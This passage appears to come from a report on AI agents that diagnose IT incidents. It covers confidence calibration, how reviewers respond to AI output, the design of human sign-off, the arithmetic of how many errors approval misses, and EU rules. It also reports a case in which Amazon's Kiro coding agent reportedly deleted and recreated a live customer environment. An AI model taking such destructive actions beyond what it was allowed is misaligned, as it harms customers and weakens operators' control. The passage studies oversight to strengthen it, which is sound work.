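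An estimator like PACE-LM also has trouble with new kinds of incident, because it scores a diagnosis by its resemblance to old ones. If every payment failure on record came from a deployment, a diagnosis that blames a deployment will look well supported even when the new failure has another cause. PACE-LM's first score helps somewhat when nothing similar is on record, but not much when the old incidents look similar and had a different cause.

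Confidence scores can also become poorly calibrated during long investigations. Lin and colleagues found that averaging over all stages of a run hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages. A team should check calibration separately for different kinds of incident and lengths of investigation, and check it again whenever the team changes the model or its tools.

### One number for several doubts

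A diagnosis usually makes at least three claims, and the evidence for them can differ a lot. At 14:22 a careful engineer might rate the parts of the payment diagnosis like this:

| Part | Claim | Reasonable confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Card payments are failing | 99% |
| Component | The fault is in the payments service | 85% |
| Cause | The 14:05 deployment introduced it | 40% |

A single 90% could refer to any of these or some mixture. In the file-upload incident that Tran and colleagues examined, a high score would have been justified for the symptom but badly misleading for the cause.

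The evaluation of *Diviner* measures correctness and supporting evidence separately. The agent found the exact cause in 45% of cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Its average score for groundedness, which is how well the cited evidence supported its claims and reasoning, was 80%. In a controlled test, two versions with different models found the exact cause about equally often (30% and 31%), but their groundedness scores were 65% and 74%. This is a good reason not to treat a groundedness score as the probability that an answer is right.

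Separate confidence scores are hard to combine into a total because the steps may not be independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both need heads on the same coin toss, the chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. An agent's steps often share inputs, so one bad log can cause several to fail at once.

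A single score also doesn't show how to reduce the doubt. If the question is ambiguous, the agent should ask the engineer what they meant, and if the agent lacks a fact, it should look that fact up. If a log query failed, someone may need to grant access.

### How people respond to numbers, hedges and long answers

Readers trust an answer less when it hedges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. Their confidence fell clearly when an answer began "I am not sure" and rose when it began "I am sure". With the model's ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The model's internal probabilities separated the two much better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78.

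Readers were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and the hedge. The long explanations did not help them spot errors (AUC of 0.54, against 0.57 for the answer and hedge alone). Padding a diagnosis with background may therefore make readers trust it more without helping them judge whether it is correct.

Steyvers and colleagues then used only the responses in which the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But when readers had to answer multiple-choice questions themselves, the matching did not improve their accuracy. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. An on-call engineer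 is in a better position, because an engineer who doubts the deployment theory can run another query.

Showing confidence as a number has had mixed results. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people forecasts of rain and loan repayment. Calibrating the forecasts did not by itself bring people's decisions closer to them. The researchers then exaggerated the calibrated numbers to offset people's known tendency to underweight high probabilities. By their formula, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%. Decisions followed the exaggerated numbers more closely, though reported trust did not change. Exaggeration would be a poor choice for an incident tool because engineers who kept count would find that the numbers were wrong.

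Low confidence scores seem to make people more careful. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, clinicians trusted the system less, agreed with it less and took longer when it displayed low confidence. High displayed confidence raised their trust slightly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated confidence in their own decisions slightly higher when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 out of 7) than when it was low (5.6).

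In the largest experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 Americans a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources or none of these. The displays slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but only until they learned whether the answer was right.

Warren and colleagues found a more basic problem in earlier interviews with eight people, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Engineers may know more about probability, but they could easily misread a percentage too, because NeuBird's and PACE-LM's measure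 different things.

### Showing a score or showing the evidence

The main argument for showing a confidence score is speed. During an outage an engineer can read a colour in a second, and four of the six engineers interviewed for *ARGUS* found its full messages too dense to use under stress. There is also some evidence that scores improve decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 medical study in which diagnoses were better when AI help included confidence scores than when it didn't, although in the paper's own question-answering experiment confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched answers. Without a score, readers still judge confidence from tone and length, which are poor guides.

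*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but also research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. Explanations may not improve accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding the AI's explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident.

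A list of rival hypotheses is probably better than a longer explanation of one, because it gives the engineer something to test. For the payment failure it could be as short as this:

| Hypothesis | State | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The 14:05 deployment broke payments | Unresolved | See whether the old version fails too |
| The connection to the card processor is failing | Not checked: no access to connection logs | Read the connection logs |

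The second row would have led the engineer to the expired certificate, but adding a percentage to the first row could not have. The second row's approach seems the better default for an unconfirmed cause, particularly in a team with too few past incidents to calibrate a score. A team with enough past incidents could add a count, such as "12 of the last 20 diagnoses like this were right", which is harder to misread than "60% confident".

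The evidence for this preference is indirect, because most of these experiments tested members of the public or clinicians, and none compared the two displays among on-call engineers. A team could make a rough comparison by hiding the score in a random half of its incidents and counting how often responders acted on a wrong diagnosis in each half.

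## Human sign-off and how many errors it catches

If checks and confidence displays leave it unclear whether a stated cause is correct, someone still has to decide whether to publish it. A sign-off requires a named person to approve an output before anyone publishes it or acts on it. This protects readers only if that person catches errors, which depends partly on how the team designs the sign-off.

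### Building an approval step

In the payment example, a model drafts a status update at 14:30: "We have found the cause and are reversing a recent change." Suppose the shop wants an engineer to approve such updates before customers see them. The team has several choices to make:

| Choice | Easy version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Text under review | Whatever the draft says when it goes out | A fixed copy of the 14:30 wording |
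| What the reviewer sees | The draft | The draft, the evidence for each claim, and a list of logs the model could not read |
| Who may approve | Anyone in the channel | An engineer who can open those logs |
| What approval means | "Fine to send" | "I have checked that this is the cause" |
| What the software records | "Approved, 14:31" | The reviewer's name, the time, the exact wording and the evidence opened |
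| If nobody answers | The draft goes out after five minutes | The draft waits, and the software asks someone else |
| If the text changes later | The approval still stands | The new wording needs a new approval |

Approval of an action is easily mistaken for agreement with the diagnosis behind it. An engineer can sensibly approve a rollback while seeing only a 40% chance that the deployment caused the incident, because a rollback may take little effort to try. If the record shows only "approved by Tom", whoever writes the post-incident report may think that Tom confirmed the cause. An accepted hypothesis in CloudWatch is ambiguous in the same way. Separate buttons for "try this" and "this is true" would help.

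Setting a time limit for sign-off is difficult because the reviewer is often busy fixing the outage. If drafts go out automatically after five minutes, they will go out unreviewed when people are busiest. If they wait indefinitely for approval, customers hear nothing. A holding message that contains only confirmed facts, such as "Some payments have been failing since 14:10", avoids both problems.

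### Approval in three products

*What is @incident?* describes incident.io's chat agent, which drafts escalations (requests to page more people) for someone to accept, edit or decline. The agent pages immediately only if the user asks it to page one named person. It also drafts updates for the public status page but never publishes them.

The agent makes most other changes without a draft. If an engineer asks it to change the severity, rewrite the summary or close the incident, it does so, then reports what it did. It works with the engineer's permissions and records each action under the engineer's name. It can also post a finding in the incident channel "attributed to you". A colleague who sees the deployment theory there under Tom's name could easily think Tom had worked it out, when he had only asked the agent to post it.

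When PagerDuty announced its first generative features, it said that a person had to validate and refine each drafted postmortem before releasing it more widely. The announcement doesn't define validation or describe any control that enforces it. PagerDuty's *AI‑Powered Incident Communications from Slack in Early Access* (2026) describes a newer feature that lets responders draft and publish status page updates from one window in Slack, with a model refining the template. A person still starts the process and publishes the update, but the same hurried responder can draft, check and publish it.

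Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs problems in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings. In Review mode the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and in Autonomous mode it acts and then reports. Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve actions.

The Approve and Deny buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails and post in Teams without approval unless the team adds its own controls. For example, an administrator would have to approve a rollback of the payments service, but the agent could email the whole company that the deployment was to blame without anyone approving the message.

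Each incident response plan defaults to Autonomous, even though the agent as a whole defaults to Review and Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. Microsoft's documentation was stricter in July 2025, when it required a user's approval for any action the agent took on that user's behalf.

Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* includes a sample approval request. At 3:47 a.m., an application is using 94% of its memory, and the agent recommends a restart. Its evidence is that memory has been climbing since 1:30, nobody has deployed anything recently, and a restart fixed a similar problem in January. Once a person approves, the agent restarts the application, detects that memory has fallen to 42%, and reports the incident as resolved.

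This is decent evidence for a restart, but it doesn't explain why memory keeps climbing, and the January incident suggests that it will climb again. The request also doesn't list what the agent could not check. Approving the request is reasonable, but approval doesn't confirm anything about the cause. The audit trail has fields for the operation, the time, the diagnosis behind it, the result and the agent's identity, but Microsoft lists no field for the approver.

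### How many errors remain

Three rates determine how many errors survive an approval step:

- *p* is the share of drafts that are wrong.
- *d* is the detection rate, or the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejects.
- *f* is the false-rejection rate, or the share of correct drafts that the reviewer rejects.

The share of approved drafts that are wrong is then

error share = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

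The error rate after sign-off is the number of wrong drafts approved divided by the total number approved. Two hypothetical reviewers each check 1,000 drafts. In the first reviewer's batch, 42% of the drafts are wrong, a figure taken from the share of comparisons in which Google's analysts found a factual problem with a generated summary.

| | Poor drafts, alert reviewer | Good drafts, less alert reviewer |
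|---|---|---|
| Error rate *p* | 42% | 5% |
| Detection rate *d* | 80% | 50% |
| False-rejection rate *f* | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong drafts approved | 84 | 25 |
| Correct drafts approved | 551 | about 903 |
| **Error share after approval** | **13%** | **3%** |

The alert reviewer catches 80% of the errors, but about one in eight of the drafts they pass on is still wrong. The less alert reviewer passes on a much smaller share of wrong drafts, mainly because the drafts had fewer errors to begin with. If that reviewer had also caught 80% of the errors, about 1% of the drafts they passed on would have been wrong.

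False rejections hardly change the error share, but they waste work. About two-thirds of the drafts that the less alert reviewer rejects are correct. If a reviewer rejects wrong and correct drafts at the same rate (*d* = *f*), the formula reduces to *p*. Rejecting drafts at random therefore doesn't lower the error share, however many the reviewer rejects.

The formula treats rejected drafts as discarded, but in practice someone usually corrects and resubmits them, and a corrected draft can contain new errors. The rates also apply to whole drafts, so a long report with one false sentence counts the same as one that is false throughout.

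### Why detection may fall as errors become rare

The two reviewers detect errors at different rates because a better tool may well make its reviewers worse at catching them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the psychologists Mosier and Skitka to explain one reason: people trust an accurate system more, so they are less likely to notice when it fails.

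Checking also becomes less rewarding as drafts improve. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors. The reviewer finds an error about every 30 minutes when 42% of drafts are wrong, but needs over four hours to find one when 5% are wrong. Someone who has found nothing all week has less reason to open the next log and less practice at recognising a bad diagnosis. Similarly, people who search images for targets such as weapons in luggage tend to miss a larger share when targets are rarer.

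The errors may also get harder to spot as models improve. A weak model might wrongly attribute a failure to a service that doesn't exist, while a strong one is more likely to attribute it to a real deployment that happened five minutes earlier.

If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors after a model improves, the improvement can be cancelled out. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 20 wrong drafts per 1,000 get through. If a new model halves the error rate to 5% but reviewers now catch only 60%, 20 still get through. The share caught may not fall that far, particularly if the check is a quick query with a clear answer, so a team would have to measure it.

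### The nurse study

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University describe how they tested professionals' responses to good, mediocre and bad AI advice. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient, up to a maximum of 10. A good rating was high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

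The participants worked under four conditions:

1. No AI help.
2. A percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care, according to the AI.
3. AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's record.
4. Both the percentage and the annotations.

All of them could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so they had the means to notice a wrong prediction.

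Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other cases without help. For example, if they normally rated emergencies four points higher than other cases, a 100% drop would mean that a misleading prediction moved their rating by about four points, enough to make an emergency look routine.

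The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and when it got these wrong, the nurses tended to follow it. Based on their analysis, Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. They don't think the nurses were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

The annotations made little difference when participants also saw the percentage, even when the highlighted data did not support that percentage. In Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". This is a concern for approval screens that put a firm conclusion above the evidence.

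Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated patients instead of approving text, so the study gives no detection rate to put into the formula. Students may be easier to mislead than experienced engineers. Morey, Rayo and Woods doubt this and say years of experience don't reliably predict who recovers from AI mistakes. But in the pathology experiment on anchoring, more experienced people relied less on the AI. Experience probably helps in some tasks, but a team shouldn't assume it will be enough.

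### What is known about operations staff

Bono's phishing trial does provide rates for operations staff. About 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right, so if it clears 2,000 emails, about 100 of them should be malicious. The trial's rates would then give these results:

| | Analysts who see the verdict | Analysts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught | 54 | 83 |
| Malicious emails missed | 46 | 17 |
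| Harmless emails wrongly flagged | 266 | 665 |
| Share of passed emails that are malicious | 2.7% | 1.4% |

The first column is close to the invented case of the less alert reviewer. When reviewers see the verdict, the team investigates about 400 fewer harmless emails but lets through 29 more malicious ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 29 emails could do.

It is uncertain whether engineers would do as well with a generated root cause. An email is short and contains much of the evidence, while a diagnosis may depend on a log that nobody has opened. But an engineer can run a query and get a definite answer. The Google study of incident summaries doesn't resolve this, because its analysts corrected many drafts but nobody counted the errors they left in.

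### Ways to catch more errors

Reviewers can write down their own explanation before seeing the model's. For the payment failure, the software might show an engineer the error graph with a prompt to list what changed at about 14:10. An engineer who lists both the deployment and the certificate already has another explanation to consider when the model attributes the failure to the deployment.

The results above give some reason to try having reviewers answer before they see the model's answer. The nurses judged some cases well until they saw a misleading prediction, and Bono's analysts missed far fewer malicious emails without the agent. But these results compare people with and without AI advice, so they don't show that people who answer first will stick to a correct answer once they see the model's. Answering first also takes time, and Bono's unaided analysts flagged many more harmless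 emails.

The nurses had the evidence in front of them and still followed the prediction, so an approval step should probably require the reviewer to use the evidence. For example, before approving the deployment theory, an engineer might have to enter the first error message from the payments service's connection log. The draft doesn't include that message, so the engineer would have to open the log, and would find the expired certificate there. An engineer without access to the log couldn't enter the message, and the claim would stay unchecked.

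However, somebody has to choose the right log. If the box asked for the time of the deployment, the engineer would enter 14:05 and feel more confident in a false diagnosis. Long checklists also encourage people to tick boxes without looking. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation study, cites reviews that link over-reliance on medical software to complex tasks, mental load and the effort of verifying an answer. One short, decisive check is therefore probably better than ten routine ones.

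Rejecting a draft should be as easy as approving it, because extra work discouraged corrections in an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A form that requires a written reason for rejections but not approvals creates the same problem.

Suppose a second person also reviews the 1,000 poor drafts from the first example. Each reviewer catches 80% of errors, and either can reject a draft. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer catches 80% of the 84 errors the first one missed. About 17 remain, and the error share falls from 13% to 3%.

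The two reviewers' mistakes probably won't be independent. Both may lack access to the connection logs, or the second may relax after seeing the first one's approval. If the second reviewer catches only a quarter of the 84 errors, 63 remain and the error share is still 11%. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first verdict, and ideally from different evidence. For the payment failure, the second reviewer could be someone at the card processor, whose own logs show the expired certificate.

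**Planted errors.** A team can insert known errors into drafts and count how many its reviewers catch. Airport security software does this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and recording whether the screener notices. This measures detection directly and makes errors less rare, which may help keep reviewers alert.

Estimating the detection rate precisely takes a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The errors also have to resemble real ones. Changing the time 14:10 to 41:10 would test almost nothing. Blaming a plausible deployment for an outage caused by an expired certificate would test whether reviewers catch a wrong cause, which is a more important mistake. A false cause planted during a live outage could prolong it, so it is safer to plant errors in practice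 drills and old incidents. The software must also remove every planted error before anyone publishes the text.

Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, poorly and in between, and reporting the results for each group separately. An average would have hidden their main result, because large gains on some cases can offset very poor results on others. An operations team could run a small version of this test by replaying 30 old incidents with correct, vague and false diagnoses.

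### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject. When reviewers approve 97% of what a model writes, a manager may conclude that they aren't really checking. In the terms of the formula,

override rate = pd + (1 − p)f.

A low rate can come from careless reviewers or from good drafts. The three invented teams below show how little the override rate reveals alone:

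| Team | *p* | *d* | *f* | Override rate | Error share after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, careful reviewers | 2% | 90% | 1% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Poor drafts, careless reviewers | 42% | 5% | 1% | 3% | 41% |
| Poor drafts, random rejection | 42% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 42% |

The careful and careless teams have the same override rate. The team that rejects drafts at random looks the most demanding of the three but has the worst results. In the more realistic calculation above, based on Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts would overrule the agent on 320 of 2,000 emails, or 16%. They would miss nearly half of the malicious emails, even though that override rate might make them look attentive.

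To prove careless approval from a low override rate, a team also needs to know the error rate of the drafts. If 42% of the drafts are wrong and reviewers reject only 3% of all drafts, they catch at most about 7% of the errors (0.03 / 0.42).

To estimate the error rate, someone can take a random sample of drafts, both approved and rejected, and check them against the evidence without seeing the original verdicts. This works better a few weeks later, when the team is more likely to know the true cause. The team should also count factual edits as overrides, because a reviewer who changes "deployment" to "expired certificate" and then approves the draft has caught an error that a count of rejections would miss.

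A low override rate can also make a tool look more reliable than it is. Microsoft advises teams to start its agent in Review mode, watch its recommendations for two to four weeks and switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. Consistent approval could mean that the agent is reliable or that reviewers are approving its recommendations without checking them. Even with perfect reviewers, a few weeks may be too short. If a team approves 20 restarts and all of them prove correct, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

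### What EU law requires

**Human oversight under the AI Act.** *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias (the article's term).

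Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. It doesn't set a detection rate for errors or require a provider to show that reviewers catch them. The forum post on human oversight criticises Article 14 for ignoring that more accurate systems may be harder to supervise.

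Most tools that write incident text probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, drawing on draft guidelines, classes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre as high-risk, but not AI for managing trouble tickets. Changes to the Act that the European Union adopted in 2026 also exclude systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The duties for listed systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

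Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. Its wording appears in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. An organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

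Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. Internal company communications do not count, so channel summaries, tickets and internal post-incident reports need no label under this rule. A public status page counts as published, but it needs a label only if its subject is also of public interest. An hour of failed payments at one online shop probably isn't, but an outage at a large bank or a public health service might well be.

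Under the guidelines, the exemption requires someone with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and check its facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't qualify, and neither would a support manager's reading of the 14:30 update for tone. An engineer who checked the update against the connection logs would meet the standard.

Any substantive change that an AI system makes after sign-off ends the exemption. If an engineer approves an update at 14:31 and a model rewrites it for social media at 14:40, someone has to review the new version or label it. The organisation also has to state who holds editorial responsibility, in a place the public can easily find. The company itself can hold that responsibility, so the engineer who approves the update doesn't have to.

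The exemption makes the label less informative for readers. Customers cannot tell whether a person wrote an unlabelled update on a matter of public interest, a model wrote it and a person checked it, or a model wrote it and the company wrongly counted a quick click as review.

Article 50 also requires the makers of generative tools to mark the tools' output in a form software can detect. Makers of tools already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes a narrow exemption for some business and industrial uses. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

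The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major incidents. Firms reported 3,383 in 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Advisera's *DORA Chapter 3 Article 19* sets out three stages: an initial notification, an intermediate report when the situation changes, and a final report once the firm has completed its root cause analysis and has actual impact figures. The final report must include the root causes and when the firm addressed them, according to Advisera's *CDR 2025-301 Article 4*.

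These provisions govern what a firm reports and when, whether a person or a model drafts the text. They don't require a separate human sign-off for generated text, but a firm that submits a model's guess as its root cause has still given its regulator a false report. The European Union's official templates let firms update earlier information in the intermediate and final reports, so a firm can correct a mistake there only if someone discovers it before the final report. This is another reason to check the cause before signing off.

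The **NIS2** directive sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in essential and important sectors, through each member state's national law. They must report incidents that significantly affect their services and, where appropriate, tell the affected customers, according to Eduverse's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*. A notification with an initial assessment is due within 72 hours of the organisation becoming aware of the incident, and a final report is due within a month of that notification, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*.

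NIS2 allows the final report to give a likely cause or kind of threat rather than a confirmed one, so an organisation that is still unsure can keep the word "probably". If a model drafts the report from a ticket that contains only "Deployment, 14:05", the reviewer has to add that word.

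## Deciding which outputs need a person's approval

Checking everything a model writes during an incident would take engineers away from the outage, so a team has to choose which outputs to hold for approval. Part of that choice is arithmetic, and the rest depends on whether an agent should respond to an alert before any person does. Practitioners disagreed about this throughout the summer of 2026.

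### When a review pays for itself

As before, *p* is the error rate and *d* is the reviewer's detection rate. Let *L* be the loss when a wrong output gets through, and *c* the cost of a review, including any delay. On average, a review pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a wrong output causes 60 minutes of work, the reviewer catches 70% of errors and a review takes three minutes. If 10% of outputs are wrong, each review saves an average of 0.10 × 0.70 × 60 = 4.2 minutes, which is more than the review takes. If 5% are wrong, it saves only 2.1 minutes. Review saves time overall when more than about 7% of outputs are wrong.

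The rule ignores correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a fuller method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares the expected value of each option, using the person's and the machine's rates of misses and false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions, the benefit of right ones, and how common failures are. In the example with 10% errors, suppose the reviewer also rejects 10% of correct outputs and each false rejection wastes 15 minutes. This wastes an average of 0.90 × 0.10 × 15 = 1.35 minutes per output, which reduces the saving to 2.85 minutes, so the review no longer saves time overall.

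*L* is the hardest value to estimate because a few very bad cases can account for most of it. If 99 out of 100 wrong rollbacks waste five minutes each and the other destroys data that takes 50 hours to rebuild, the average loss is about 35 minutes. A team that has seen only the five-minute cases would estimate *L* at five minutes.

### Five outputs from the payment failure

The table applies the rule to the payment example, using invented figures and a 70% detection rate in every row. Losses and costs are in minutes of work, and a minute of outage counts as ten minutes of work. The rollback has two rows because whether it needs approval depends on what it could damage.

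| Output | Error rate | Loss if wrong | Cost of review | Average saving | Review first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private summary for a newcomer | 40% | 5 | 3 | 1.4 | No |
| Public status update | 20% | 120 | 10 | 16.8 | Yes |
| Read-only query | 30% | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | No |
| Rollback that is easy to undo | 60% | 5 | 15 | 2.1 | No |
| Rollback that could lose orders | 60% | 240 | 15 | 101 | Yes |
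| Report to a regulator | 10% | 2,400 | 60 | 168 | Yes |

The private summary has a high error rate, close to the share of drafts that needed at least moderate correction in Google's study. But a newcomer who reads a wrong summary loses only a few minutes and can ask someone. An error can do more harm once somebody pastes the summary into a ticket or a model uses it to draft the post-incident report, so skipping the review is safe only if the summary keeps its "unchecked" label.

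A bad read-only query usually wastes a minute of the agent's time. The exceptions are queries heavy enough to slow a struggling database and queries that copy customer data into a channel where it doesn't belong.

The 60% for the rollback comes from the careful engineer who gave the deployment theory a 40% chance. Three minutes of checking prolongs the outage only if the rollback would have worked, so the expected delay is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 minutes of outage. That is equivalent to 12 minutes of work, plus the reviewer's own three. If the rollback is easy to undo and someone else keeps looking for other causes, it's better to try it without the check. If the new version changed how the shop stores orders, rolling back could lose every order since 14:05, and the check is well worth doing.

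The report to the regulator is rarely so urgent that an hour's delay for review matters, and the review would be worthwhile even at an error rate of 4%. The firm is also accountable for what it tells a regulator, which is not included in the calculation.

A team can also reduce the loss from a wrong action instead of adding a reviewer. On its architecture blog, AWS describes software that saves a system's state before an agent acts, so operators can recover if the action is wrong. The software also scores each agent, gives more autonomy to agents that keep their scores up, and blocks dangerous actions before they run. A calibrated confidence score would also help, because the team could then use a separate error rate for each diagnosis.

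### What checking costs in practice

Few teams know their own values for this formula. The broadest figures come from Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, which surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% frequently use agents to work out why their systems broke, but 56% cannot measure the quality of the agents' output. Although 85% think it is important to see when a model invents an answer, only 58% say they can reliably catch it.

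The 58% is the share of respondents who say they reliably catch invented answers. It doesn't measure what proportion they catch, which they can't easily know because they don't notice the ones they miss. If both figures cover everyone in the survey, at least one respondent in seven claims to catch invented answers reliably but has no way to measure output quality.

A large majority said agents helped them spot problems sooner, and many said recovery was quicker, but 14% said recovery had become slower. One possible reason is the time engineers spend double-checking an agent's reasoning before they trust its answer, which Pogorelec calls the "verification tax". The records needed for that checking also cost money. In *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026), a Splunk executive says that an agent in production emits four to five times more telemetry.

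All of this is opinion, gathered by a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, and the figures don't come from timed recoveries. John Allspaw of Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that studies how people handle incidents, gives a good reason to time them. In a question-and-answer session in Salter's (2026) *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, he cites a 2025 study by the research group METR. Software developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they had actually been 19% slower. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may be gone, but people may still misjudge the time they save.

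Allspaw's colleague Beth Adele Long finds an AI's "wall of text" much harder to evaluate during an incident than a colleague's short statement. Engineers know which colleagues to believe. They give more weight to someone with five years on the system than to a new hire, and less to someone who is "often wrong, never in doubt", a group in which Long includes most AI. Length also affects the rule's result. If a wordy diagnosis takes five minutes to check instead of three, the break-even error rate in the first example rises from 7% to 12%, so review is no longer worthwhile at a 10% error rate.

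Managers seem to worry much more about what AI agents do than about what they write. Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), a survey of 300 IT decision-makers, found that 85% were comfortable with AI doing read-only investigation and 84% with it recommending a fix. Comfort fell to 56% for changes to code or configuration, 52% for fully automatic repair and 50% for deploying changes to production. That drop makes sense, but it is odder that respondents were about as comfortable with recommendations as with investigation. A recommendation usually rests on an inferred cause, and a wrong cause can end up in a report even if nobody carries out the fix.

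### The Kiro team's agent

The Amazon team behind Kiro lets its agent investigate freely but leaves decisions to people. Somarouthu describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when replies from a model Kiro uses were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher started an agent session. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. It narrowed the cause to a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis, weighed the choice and typed one sentence.

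The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put controls on the rest. Suppose an agent with this share of reads makes 25,000 calls a month. At three minutes per approval, approving every call would take 1,250 hours a month, while approving only the calls that change something would take about 39. The agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, so even a badly mistaken investigation is unlikely to damage them.

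The diagnosis is still text that other people will read and reuse. Each claim in it links to the query that produced it. When a judgement is ambiguous, the system asks models from three companies and collects more evidence if they disagree.

The closest figure to an error rate in Somarouthu's account is "hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs", from a remark about how the team stores lessons. That could mean 200 corrections in 9,000 runs (about 2%) or 900 in 2,000 (45%). Some runs may have needed several corrections, and the count excludes mistakes that nobody noticed. The break-even rate in the first example is 7%, so these figures are too vague to show whether reviewing every diagnosis would be worthwhile.

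An agent with wider permissions can do much more damage. According to *When AI Agents Break Production*, a post on a developers' site, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's Kiro coding agent caused a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025 by deleting and recreating a live customer environment. AWS attributed the disruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not to AI. Whichever explanation is right, an agent with read-only access could not have deleted the environment.

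### The case for agents as first responders

Boris Tane argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that keeping a person at the front of the process is a mistake. He is building a company on this idea, so he has a commercial interest in it, but the argument is serious.

Teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers unnecessarily, so they ignore weak signals, such as the slowest requests getting 3% slower or a queue that is slightly longer than usual for the day. Some of these are early signs of outages. If an agent can investigate at almost no cost, a team can run thousands of checks instead of fifty. Agents already write much of the code, so production changes faster than people can work out what broke.

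Tane's agent would close false alarms with its reasoning attached, investigate the rest and fix what it can. It would page a person only for something novel, after assembling the evidence. Many fixes would arrive as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that an engineer must still accept or reject.

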